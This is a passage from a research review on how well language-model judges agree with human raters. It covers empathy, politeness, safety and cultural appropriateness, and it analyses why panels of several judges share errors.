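The comparison favours the judge in two ways. First, the judge is compared with the median of three experts, which is easier to match than one expert. If the formula for correlations with an average holds roughly here, agreement of 0.60 with the median corresponds to about 0.51 with a single expert, or 88% of the expert level. Second, the judge was given a long guide to empathic communication and three examples with expert scores, while most crowdworkers had little or no training. The experts were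 among the paper's authors, so the judge may have learned this team's idea of empathy. That is useful for applying the idea at scale but doesn't show that it is right.

On the six criteria about making someone feel understood or cared for, the people who had asked for support agreed more with the crowd (weighted kappa 0.33) than with the experts (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that both the crowd and the support-seekers inflated their ratings. This could explain much of the gap, because weighted kappa also falls when one group rates more strictly than another. But agreement with experts may be the wrong target if the aim is to predict how a reply makes its recipient feel.

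### Do concrete criteria explain where judges do well?

Judges do best on criteria that are visible in the text, such as questions and advice. On the five clearest of these (practical advice, unsolicited advice, exploring, encouraging the person to say more and shifting the focus to oneself), the judge's kappa averages 0.74 and the experts' 0.72. On the six criteria about how the reply makes someone feel, the judge averages 0.57 and the experts 0.59. Concrete criteria seem to help people and judges about equally. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes a similar "concreteness gradient".

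Across the 21 criteria, agreement among experts correlates at 0.67 with agreement between the judge and the experts, so it explains only about 45% of the variation in how well the judge matches them. The judge did worst on dismissing emotions, where it hardly matched the experts even though they agreed moderately with each other. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better. In one conversation, the supporter says that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has, while one crowdworker called it validating.

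A criterion's difficulty also varies between studies. Of the four empathy criteria in the therapy study, the judge agreed with people most on interpretation (0.75) and exploration (0.73), and least on emotional reactions (0.60). Emotional reactions was also one of the two criteria on which people agreed least with each other. But for Kumar and colleagues' experts, communicating understanding (called "interpretations" in their framework) was among the hardest criteria, and warmth was easier. Difficulty probably depends on the definition and the texts as well as the kind of behaviour.

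Agreement can also depend on which model wrote the replies. *EmplifAI* (2026), a dataset of Japanese medical conversations, reports that Gemini's empathy judgments aligned substantially with people's when it judged smaller models' replies, but showed clear limitations when it judged GPT's replies.

### A restrained reply to bereavement

Suppose a user writes, "My father died on Tuesday. I have to speak at the funeral." A chatbot replies, "Please accept my condolences. If it would be useful, I can help you prepare the speech." Ten raters find this respectful because the chatbot does not tell the user how they feel or press for details. Ten others find it cold because it never acknowledges how the user must feel, and they prefer this reply: "I'm so sorry. Losing your father and having to speak so soon must feel overwhelming. What has been hardest? I'm here for you."

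A developer writes a rubric that gives one point each for naming the feeling, reflecting the user's situation, asking an open question and promising to stay. The restrained reply scores 0 out of 4 and the warm reply scores 4. A better judge would give the same scores, because the developer's choice of criteria already determines how reserve is scored.

Another developer could give points for offering condolences, not presuming to know the mourner's feelings, not pressing for details and offering practical help. The restrained reply would then score 4 and the warm one 1. Under either rubric, the judge's preference matches that of 10 of the 20 raters, so its overall agreement is 50%, but the rubric determines which group of raters it matches.

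The guide in Kumar and colleagues' prompt resembles the first rubric. Its advice is to "Validate First, Solve Later", repeat the person's words, ask open questions and promise not to leave. The guide comes before the conversation in the prompt, so a judge that follows it would probably mark the restrained reply down.

There is some evidence that many people share the guide's preferences. In a follow-up by the same group, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), independent raters reliably chose conversations that fit such criteria as expressing more empathy. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people rated language models' replies to Reddit users as more empathic than human replies (about 4.2 versus 3.7), although the models tended to follow a template. A rubric based on explicit validation may therefore be reasonable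 for a general audience. But a particular mourner may find a reply that expresses more empathy less welcome, and average ratings don't show which mourners prefer restraint.

### Showing emotion in the United States, Mexico and Chile

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people on how strongly they would show emotions in different cultures. The human data came from an earlier survey of 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. Participants imagined discussing four situations with friends and family: their own success or failure in a test, and good or bad news about people close to them. They rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each emotion.

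The study divides social emotions into engaging emotions, which strengthen ties with others, and disengaging emotions, which assert the individual. Either kind can be positive or negative. The last three columns show Kendall's W, which measures agreement among the models from 0 (unrelated rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

| Class | Emotions | United States | Mexico | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
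| Positive, engaging | closeness, friendly feelings | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Positive, disengaging | self-esteem, pride | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Negative, engaging | guilt, shame | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Negative, disengaging | anger, frustration | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

One table in the paper swaps anger and guilt, probably by mistake, since the paper classes guilt as engaging in both its definitions and its discussion of results.

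The six models were a small OpenAI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B. For each country, each model answered every question 190 times as a person from that country, in Spanish for Mexico and Chile. Each model was prompted to imagine that it could feel emotions and to rate how strongly it would express them. The models therefore predicted how such a person would express emotion, rather than judging anyone else's expression.

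| Pattern in the human data | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|
| Latin Americans express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | 6 of 6 |
| European Americans do the reverse | 0 of 6 |
| Among positive emotions, both groups favour engaging ones | 6 of 6 |
| This gap is larger among Latin Americans | 0 of 6 |
| Among negative emotions, both groups favour disengaging ones | 5 of 6 |
| This gap is larger among European Americans | 2 of 6 |
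| Latin Americans are more expressive overall | 2 of 6 |

The models' success with the overall Latin American pattern is weak evidence of cultural knowledge, because they favoured engaging emotions for everyone. The models' ratings correlated with one another at 0.72 on average but with people's at only 0.47. People's answers were also much more varied, equivalent to using about five of the six grades equally often, compared with about three for the models.

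These ratings may be a poor guide to how the models would grade a text. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked the models directly which group would express an emotion more strongly, four chose Latin Americans more often, in line with the human data. Qwen and Mistral chose Latin Americans only 2% and 14% of the time, even though they were the two models whose separate ratings had shown the human pattern. To learn whether a model can judge if showing pride is fitting in Chile, researchers would have to ask Chileans and the model to judge the same examples of people showing pride.

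### Politeness

Politeness studies separate recognising how someone is being polite from deciding whether they are polite enough. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a judge identified politeness strategies in remarks from a game of deception. Two researchers agreed on 43 of 52 rewritten remarks, and the judge matched them on 91% of those 43, with a kappa of 0.88. The judge's task was easier because this comparison excludes the nine remarks on which the researchers disagreed.

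Kappa fell to 0.59 on a dataset of feedback about performances such as recitals, from *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025). The judge recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only one of the 14 in which the speaker merely hinted at criticism.

Blunt remarks are more concrete than hints, but the judge also had less information than the human raters, who knew what the speaker really thought. If someone privately gives a recital 0 out of 3 and says "It was interesting", the remark is a veiled criticism, but the words alone could be sincere. A fair test would hide the private score from the human raters too, or show it to the judge.

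Even a judge that recognises every strategy could apply the wrong standard of politeness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study of taarof, a Persian form of courtesy in which people may refuse an offer several times before accepting. Where taarof was expected, leading models fell more than 40% short of native speakers and tended towards Western directness. The study concerns how models behave, but a judge with the same tendency could mistake a ritual refusal for a real one and penalise a reply that politely repeats the offer.

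## How well do judges match people on harm and cultural appropriateness?

Automated judges are much more reliable on some kinds of harmful or culturally inappropriate answers than on others. A harmful answer might explain how to injure someone, or predict a stranger's credit score without any warning. An answer can also be culturally inappropriate without endangering anyone, for example by recommending a clock as a gift for a Chinese colleague. Some of the difference in reliability shows even without human ratings, when several judges score the same answers.

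### How consistent are safety judges?

In May 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues published a test of six judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Command A. The test used 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects, and 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as whether to give someone a loan. GPT-4o mini answered them all in English, and Google Translate produced the French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu versions.

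The judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer. The table shows their agreement with one another in English as Krippendorff's alpha, with raw agreement in brackets.

| Question about the answer | Violent content | Regulated advice |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse the request? | 0.90 (95%) | 0.40 (100%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.78 (90%) | 0.19 (90%) |
| Is it safe? | 0.60 (92%) | −0.04 (74%) |
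| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.52 (81%) | 0.13 (82%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.52 (77%) | 0.54 (77%) |
| Does it handle cultural details appropriately? | 0.03 (54%) | 0.19 (85%) |

The study had no human reference labels, so these figures measure only how much the judges agreed with one another. The pattern is much the same in the other languages, although the Farsi figures for advice are identical to the French ones, which may be a copying error. The 100% for refusals of advice is rounded from 99.8%, and alpha is much lower because hardly any of these answers were refusals (the prevalence problem).

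Much of the disagreement about whether advice was safe comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. Its average agreement with the other judges was only 45%, compared with 79% to 85% for the rest. But it may have followed the rubric most closely, since the rubric's examples of unsafe content include advice in regulated fields where bad guidance can have negative consequences. Dropping it for disagreeing with the others might therefore have removed the jury's best judge.

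A single judge could also give conflicting verdicts in different languages. When asked for the credit score of a single mother in Nairobi, GPT-4o mini gave a one-sentence reply predicting a score between 700 and 750. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated this reply safe in English but unsafe in Hindi, where it cited the lack of warnings. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini rewrite each advice answer in ten ways that were supposed to preserve its meaning. Alpha for a judge's safety verdicts across the rewrites ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. Some changes of verdict may be justified, because one rewrite made the answer more cautious and another cut it to one or two sentences, which can add or remove a warning.

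### Why was cultural sensitivity so unstable?

On violent content, alpha for cultural sensitivity was between −0.04 and 0.03 in every language. The judges were asked whether the answer handled cultural information "accurately and appropriately" and told that the answer should incorporate any cultural cues in the request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations and found that it sometimes looked for cultural cues and sometimes for discrimination or stereotypes.

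Most answers to the violent requests were refusals or standard disclaimers. A short refusal mentions no cultural details and insults nobody, so a judge looking for cultural cues will fail it, while one looking for stereotypes will pass it. This probably explains much of the disagreement.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B fit that explanation. Its verdicts on cultural sensitivity were fairly stable across the six languages for violent content (alpha of 0.80), but its kappa with the other judges averaged only 0.08. It seems to have interpreted the question consistently, while other judges interpreted it in other ways. A more precise question might therefore help more than a better model, at least for these answers.

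### Do people in different countries agree about bad behaviour?

In October 2026, *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji) compared automated judges with people on six kinds of AI behaviour, including political bias, implicit stereotyping and encouraging a user's delusions. The study recruited 60 crowdworkers, five in each of 12 countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Australia, India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Egypt, Nigeria and Uganda. Each read 31 short scenes in English and said whether the AI showed the behaviour, partly showed it or did not, which gave 1,860 labels.

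The scenes tested 11 questions on which reasonable people might differ. One was whether helping with a practical task validates the belief behind it. In a Philippine scene, a user blames a visit for an illness, attributing it to *usog*, a folk explanation. The AI rejects this explanation and names medical causes, but agrees to help keep a log that includes the visit. A rater could see the log as simply useful to a doctor or as validating the belief.

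The most common answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one of the 11 questions. Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes than raters elsewhere. The paper says that countries gave opposing answers to four questions, but a figure caption says that eight questions drew all three labels. That would mean at least eight had both a "yes" and a "no".

Four models then judged the same scenes. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed best with the majority label in each country, with a weighted kappa of 0.633. Gemini 3 Flash was almost as good at 0.631 and matched the majority on 67.7% of the scenes. Agreement between individual raters from the same country was much lower:

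| Country | Weighted kappa between raters |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.54 |
| Egypt | 0.52 |
| Uganda | 0.39 |
| Pakistan | 0.37 |
| United States | 0.36 |
| Australia | 0.32 |
| Philippines | 0.30 |
| Germany | 0.20 |
| Canada | 0.17 |
| Britain | 0.15 |
| India | 0.13 |
| France | 0.10 |
| Overall | 0.28 |

Claude Opus 4.5's agreement of 0.633 is with a majority label, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.28 agreement between two people from the same country. If the formula for correlations with an average roughly holds here, Claude Opus 4.5's agreement with a single rater would be about 0.41, which is still higher than 0.28.

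All four judges agreed most with people in the countries where people agreed most with each other. Both kinds of agreement were high in Nigeria. Ayad and colleagues suggest that some apparent errors by judges may reflect different interpretations within a country. The noise ceiling, which is the highest score a perfect judge could reach, supports this. With five raters, it is about 0.93 in Nigeria but only 0.60 in France, so a lower score for France would not show that a judge understands French people less well.

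### Five raters and a model's scenes

Five raters are too few to establish a country's view of a scene. If 60% of a country's population would answer "yes", a majority of five randomly chosen raters will answer "yes" only 68% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, a judge that gave the country's most common answer could be marked wrong.

The scenes also make it hard to compare countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote separate versions for each country, 372 in all, so raters in Pakistan and Germany judged different texts. Some of the apparent cultural differences may be differences between the scenes.

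Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four candidate judges, also wrote a reason beside each possible answer, so both the people and the judges were choosing between a model's arguments. This may have made their answers more similar than if they had interpreted the scenes without help, and could partly explain why Claude Opus 4.5 seems to agree with people better than people agree with each other.

Even so, the judges varied their answers between countries less than people did. Ayad and colleagues conclude that judges tend to default to one general view, so errors on scenes where a country's raters differed from those in other countries may not show up in the overall kappa.

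### Scoring safety and culture separately

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark with 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each prompt combines a short text with an image, such as "Should I gift this?" and a picture of a clock. Giving a clock is physically harmless, but in Chinese the phrase for it sounds almost the same as one for attending a funeral. An answer that encourages the gift is therefore safe but culturally inappropriate.

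The benchmark scores each answer separately for safety and appropriateness. The safety score depends on whether the answer encourages or enables material harm, physical danger or a breach of local law. The appropriateness score depends on whether it respects local values, religion and etiquette. Models fail the two tests at different rates and on different prompts, so a single score would not show a developer what to fix.

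The harm and cultural offence scales partly overlap, because the highest grade of cultural offence includes breaking strict local laws. In one of the judge's worked examples, a model tells a user in Taiwan that a pit bull can make a wonderful pet. The reference label for this response is the worst grade on both scales, apparently because of the same legal problem.

Three people from the relevant country rated each answer in the human sample. Agreement between them varied widely:

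| Raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Singapore | 0.91–1.00 |
| South Korea, English prompts | above 0.9 |
| South Korea, Korean prompts | about 0.5 |
| India, Pakistan, Taiwan | 0.35–0.65 |

We can infer little from these differences about how much people within each country agree. The Bangladeshi raters were three volunteers who had trained on the same standards. In South Korea, a commercial supplier's raters handled the English prompts and nine of the paper's co-authors handled the Korean ones, so the drop in agreement could come from the change of language or the change of raters. Singapore's raters were recruited for Malay and Tamil, with no Chinese group, so they may have agreed about the clock without sharing the tradition that makes it a bad gift.

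### How the Pluralis judge works

The automated judge is an ensemble of models from different developers. Each model receives the prompt, the image, a written description of the image, the country, the answer, both rubrics and some worked examples. It reasons step by step before giving its labels. If the main models disagree, another model breaks the tie and people also review the case. People from the country decide cases that the ensemble marks "unsure".

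The image description matters because different models can make the same mistake. Three leading models all identified camphor cubes as sugar when a user in Singapore asked in Tamil whether they could eat the cubes. A judge that also mistook the camphor for sugar would approve a dangerous answer.

Parrish and colleagues used 70% of the human-labelled data to improve the judge's prompt. An automated process grouped the judge's disagreements with people by type, such as flagging too much Korean religious content or missing legal restrictions in Singapore. It then edited the instructions and added difficult examples for each type. It stopped once disagreement on the remaining 30% fell below a chosen threshold.

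The new prompt raised accuracy by a relative 4.7% on safety and 18.9% on cultural appropriateness. The paper does not give the starting figures, so the second gain could be a rise from 60% to 71% or from 80% to 95%. Both gains may be somewhat too high if they were measured on the same 30% used to decide when to stop.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well judges detect rare violations. For models that rarely broke the rules, the ensemble missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people found.

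The judge models in the ensemble also differed in strictness. One tested model received the top safety grade for its Hindi answers, but that grade could have been anything from "Excellent" to "Poor" depending on which judge model scored them. Parrish and colleagues therefore treat the grades as preliminary and recommend using the automated judge to sort and analyse answers, not to replace local raters.

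### Finding cultural errors in long answers

The judge in Pluralis gets a short exchange and instructions on what to look for. In *JuICE*, a benchmark from May 2026, judges have to find the errors in a long answer themselves. *JuICE* has 1,050 answers to everyday requests set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh, such as writing a story or suggesting a business idea.

For each answer, two native speakers from a pool of 44 marked every passage they found culturally or linguistically wrong. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. Native speakers then checked the marked passages, and the researchers kept only the 7,470 errors that every human checker agreed on.

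The researchers call an error "thin" if anyone could look it up and "thick" if identifying it requires interpretation, terms adapted from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. The table shows recall, the share of confirmed errors that a judge found, for the six best judges.

| Type of error | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | the Indonesian word for soybeans used for soy milk | 0.36–0.72 |
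| Wrong fact | a degree that an Indonesian university does not offer | 0.38–0.69 |
| Wrong scope | saying Indonesians expect modest dress only at religious sites | 0.28–0.47 |
| Wrong connotation | jasmine as a sign of peace, when it suggests spirits and death | 0.25–0.55 |
| Missing context | a fan in a Seoul sports bar holding a soda instead of a beer | 0.19–0.31 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned most errors to these types. In a sample, its choices agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.56, and people agreed with each other at 0.59, so the boundaries between types are uncertain. But the overall decline from errors of fact to missing context is large.

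Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best judge, with an F1 of 0.51. It found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked were confirmed errors. Claude Opus 4.7 marked fewer passages, and 55% of those were confirmed errors, but it found only 36% of the errors. In a simpler test, where judges labeled each sentence as containing an error or not, Claude Opus 4.7 was 85% accurate but found only 24% of the faulty sentences. Its accuracy stayed high because most sentences had no errors.

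### People miss errors too

The human raters also missed many errors, though these results make judges look worse than people. The raters marked an average of 2.26 errors per answer before checks removed some of their findings, while the final dataset has about 7.1 per answer. They confirmed many other errors only after a model had pointed them out.

Because two models helped to build the dataset, the researchers also tested judges on only the errors that people had found. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, at 0.48. A fair human benchmark would be the share of errors one native speaker found that the other also found independently, but the paper does not report it. The best F1 was only 0.26, partly because finding a real error that both people had missed counts as a mistake in this test.

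Thick errors made up a larger share of the errors found by people (46.5%) than of those found by Gemini 3 Pro (39.1%) or GPT-5.1 (24.0%). People also confirmed the models' findings more often than each other's. In the American data, the second person confirmed 64% of the errors the first person found, but people confirmed 84% of Gemini 3 Pro's findings and 86% of GPT-5.1's. About 70% of the errors Americans found were thick, which may have made their findings more open to dispute. The models' written explanations may also have persuaded people.

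Giving Gemma 4 31B definitions and examples of each type of error raised its recall from 0.34 to 0.39, with larger gains on thick errors than on thin ones. But it also raised more false alarms, so its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. Giving it only examples of thin errors lowered its recall for four of the five thick types. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash received definitions, examples or both. Averaged over these three settings, each model's recall for thick cultural errors rose by more than ten percentage points, but F1 fell slightly.

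### When the judge can see the norm

Judges agree with people much more closely when they can compare an answer with a written norm. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) used GPT-5 to score models' explanations of behaviour in different cultures. For each score, GPT-5 had a clear criterion and reference material, such as the relevant norm or a description of a symbol's meaning. Three trained annotators used the same rubrics to rate 400 of the responses.

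On whether a response was correct, kappa was 0.79 between GPT-5 and the annotators and 0.82 among the annotators. The other scores had the following results:

- Annotators agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.65 to 0.79. Agreement was lowest on whether an explanation reflected the norms of a particular subgroup and highest on whether it understood a symbol.
- GPT-5's scores correlated with the annotators' at 0.72 to 0.81, and the correlation was again highest for symbols.

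Symbolic meaning was the easiest aspect for GPT-5 to judge, while the six best judges in *JuICE* found only 25% to 55% of errors in connotation. The studies used different models and tasks, but one important difference is that GPT-5 was given the meaning of each symbol. A judge given the information that jasmine suggests death in Indonesia only has to check whether the answer reflects that.

Vo and Koyejo also examined the 78 responses on which GPT-5 and the annotators disagreed most. The problem was a fine distinction between subgroups in 38% of these cases, a conflict between norms in 32%, and confusion of length with logical consistency in 24%. So a written norm helps less when it doesn't specify whom it applies to or which norm takes priority when norms conflict.

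*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) used norms from the Cultural Atlas, a set of country profiles. One norm is that Indonesians do not open gifts immediately on receiving them. Models gave advice on situations where such norms apply. Two judges, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, could see the documented norm and labelled each answer as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned with it.

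Three people gave 105 labels to a sample of the answers. Gemma 4 31B matched 85.7% of the labels (kappa 0.72), and Qwen 3.6 27B matched 86.7% (kappa 0.73). The sample is small, with only 65 different answers, because all three people rated the same 20 and each rated another 15.

When the judges and people disagreed, the judges were usually stricter. People agreed with 96% of the judges' "aligned" labels, so most disagreements concerned answers that a judge had marked down. Arif and colleagues therefore consider their models' scores conservative. The Pluralis ensemble, however, was too lenient with models that rarely broke the rules, approving most of the answers in which people found a violation.

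### A narrower question

High agreement in these two studies shows that judges can compare an answer with a norm, but not that the norm is right or covers everything a local reader would notice. Vo and Koyejo's data come from more than 100 countries, and three annotators cannot have had local knowledge of them all. The annotators probably relied on the reference material, as GPT-5 did, so they would have shared any mistakes in it.

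*JuICE* tested how much a check against a norm would miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 98 of 210 answers to be consistent with the documented norm behind the request, but those answers still contained an average of 6.1 confirmed errors, compared with 8.6 in the remaining answers.

Fact-checking did even worse. When a model extracted cultural claims from the answers and checked them, F1 was 0.20 using Wikipedia and 0.12 using Google Search. For example, one answer correctly described the Korean concept of *han* as collective grief and sorrow, and a search confirmed the definition. But the answer used the word as if it were specifically about mourning the dead, which Korean annotators recognised as wrong.

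A false norm could also mislead a judge. In Arif and colleagues' main experiment, three smaller models gave advice after reading a norm that contradicted the documented one. Their share of aligned answers was 32 to 47 percentage points lower than when the prompt named only the country, and they often went wrong even where they had previously answered correctly. The experiment did not give these false norms to the judges, so it does not show how they would respond. But if judges defer to written norms in the same way, a stereotype in a rubric could produce consistent but wrong verdicts.

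### What predicts agreement?

A written norm is the best-supported predictor of agreement between judges and people. In *CURE*, GPT-5 agreed with the annotators about correctness almost as closely as the annotators agreed with one another.

Judges probably also match people better when harm is overt, but the evidence is less direct. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' judges agreed with each other much more on the safety of answers about violence than on the safety of advice, but this doesn't show how well they agreed with people. Prompt tuning in Pluralis improved the judge's accuracy much less on safety than on culture, perhaps because the judge was already closer to people on safety. Without the accuracy figures from before tuning, this is only a guess.

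Automated judges do worst when they must assess an answer without being given the relevant local knowledge, particularly when the problem is something the answer leaves out. People also find these errors hard to spot and sometimes disagree about them, so judge error doesn't account for all of the gap between judges and human raters.

The same answer can be easy or hard to judge depending on the question. Suppose a chatbot recommends a clock as a gift in Taiwan, where giving clocks is taboo. A judge can easily tell that the gift is not dangerous, and if the rubric mentions the taboo, it can easily tell that the advice is inappropriate. If the rubric covers only cultural fit in general, the judge has to recall the taboo and recognise that it applies. Developers can make some cultural questions easier to judge by having local people add specific norms to the rubric. This works only for norms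 that someone thinks to write down. Where people within a country disagree, the rubric also has to specify whose norm it is.

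## If several judges agree with one another, do they agree with people?

Developers often have several models judge the same answers, then average the scores or take a majority vote. They do this because experts and local raters are scarce, and a panel of models looks safer than a single one. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), researchers could not get experts to score every diagnosis their models produced, so they averaged scores from three companies' models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. The three judges agreed closely with one another, but their averaged scores were consistently stricter than the human panel's.

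### What averaging can cancel

The argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If every juror is right more often than wrong and the jurors err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows.

Averaged scores work in a similar way. Suppose each judge's error varies from item to item with a variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ. The error of the average of k judges then has a variance of:

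σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding judges shrinks only the part divided by k. If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.4, the variance falls from 1 for one judge to 0.60 for three and 0.47 for nine, and it never falls below 0.40. With independent errors, nine judges would bring it down to 0.11. A panel is worth this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a ρ of 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent judges. Even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 1/0.4 = 2.5.

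Averaging also doesn't remove a constant error that all the judges share. If all nine judges score one point too low, their average is one point too low as well. Its mean squared error is then 1 + 0.47 = 1.47, and most of that comes from the shared strictness.

### How much error do judges share?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement follows from another, and checked their answers against the majority answer of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

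When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, so their agreement was still informative. But nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

Newer models seem to share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers on RewardBench, a general test, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

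| Panel | Data | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | RewardBench | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71% |

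On RewardBench the three leading models made few errors, so the errors they shared did little damage. On the safety data they were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was slightly less accurate. Using leading models from different companies did not help much, because they shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. Adding weaker models helped more on the safety data.

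Hossain and colleagues also tested whether preference training causes the shared errors. They trained three small models with one such method, and the correlation fell slightly instead of rising. The training was short, so the result doesn't rule out an effect at the scale of a leading laboratory.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared 32 judges with the full distribution of people's labels. On three language-inference tasks, the judges' label shares matched those of 100 people about as closely as the shares of two to four randomly chosen people would. On 1,000 online comments rated for toxicity, the panel of 32 did only about as well as 1.5 people would. They estimate that doubling the panel on the inference tasks would add the equivalent of about 0.1 of a person or less.

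Choosing judges that make different errors can improve a panel more than adding judges. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate judges with individually weaker ones whose errors overlapped less, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. But they chose and tested the panels on the same items, so some of this gain may be luck. Diversity also has limits. The Pluralis ensemble, which combined models from different developers, missed most of the violations that people found in the best-behaved models.

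### A shared view that people don't share

Mistakes on questions with a reference answer do not show what happens when people's opinions differ. Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied such cases with 42 judges, of which 15 were ordinary models and 27 were variants the team had trained or given extra examples. They used two Indian benchmarks covering eight languages. One has 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life, each scored by three people and five judges. The other has health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, scored by 41 judges, including four of those five.

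The table shows correlations between single raters on the first benchmark.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Judge–person as share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language is correct and natural | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Answer meets the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On language, two judges agree with each other as well as two people do. If judges and people held the same view and differed only through independent errors, a judge and a person would also correlate at about 0.36. They actually correlate at 0.207, so the judges must share something that people do not. For the task's requirements, the same reasoning predicts a correlation of about 0.50, and the actual figure is 0.418. This gap is proportionally smaller, which Mukherjee and colleagues attribute to the criterion having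 a checkable answer.

### Scores as arrows

The researchers describe these results geometrically. Suppose a judge scores three answers 2, 1 and 0, and a person scores them 2, 0 and 1. Subtracting each rater's average score leaves (1, 0, −1) for the judge and (1, −1, 0) for the person. Each list defines an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer.

Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 1. Both arrows have a length of √2, and dividing 1 by the product of the lengths gives 0.5, which is the Pearson correlation. It is also the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

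θ = arccos(r)

Scores whose arrows point the same way have an angle of 0° between them, and unrelated scores have an angle of 90°. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 60°. The study ignores the sign of the correlation.

A correlation of 0.2 gives an angle of about 78°. The squared correlation is 0.04, so the judge's scores explain 4% of the variance in the person's scores.

For a single criterion, the angle contains no more information than the correlation. The geometry is more useful for separating an arrow's direction from its length, which represents the spread of the scores. A judge may rank answers much as people do but use too little of the scale. On the first benchmark, the judges' scores were 69% to 78% as spread out as one person's. On the health benchmark, the typical ordinary model's scores had less than half the human spread.

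The geometry of a judge's scores also shows whether it treats several criteria as one. The health answers had separate scores for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. If a judge's clarity and helpfulness scores always rise and fall together, the two criteria count as only one independent direction. Four directions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in the human scores, but three or fewer were enough for 11 of the 14 ordinary models. However, a judge can make many distinctions that people don't care about, and judges that used more directions did not agree noticeably better with people (a correlation of 0.12 across 40 judges).

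### Do all judges avoid extreme scores?

Essay grading offers more evidence of score compression. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), all 18 models used a narrower range of scores than people did on a scale of 1 to 6. Essays that people had scored 6 averaged 4.00 from the models, and essays scored 1 averaged 2.15. A second human rater would also produce some narrowing, because the essays with the top human score include some that the first rater overrated, and another rater will tend to score those lower.

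The models differed in severity, from about half a point stricter than people to 0.28 points more lenient. Averaging the scores of a panel can partly cancel these differences. But if every judge's scores are less spread out than people's, averaging narrows the spread further. For example, if five judges each have 73% of the human spread and their scores correlate with one another at 0.36, their average has only about 51% of the human spread.

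Judges compress the range of scores in some sets of essays but not in others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports compression in essays for Brazil's ENEM exam, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. Judges averaged 62 points above people on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below on the strongest fifth. Of four other sets of essays, two showed clear compression, one showed none, and one, a set of long narratives, showed the reverse.

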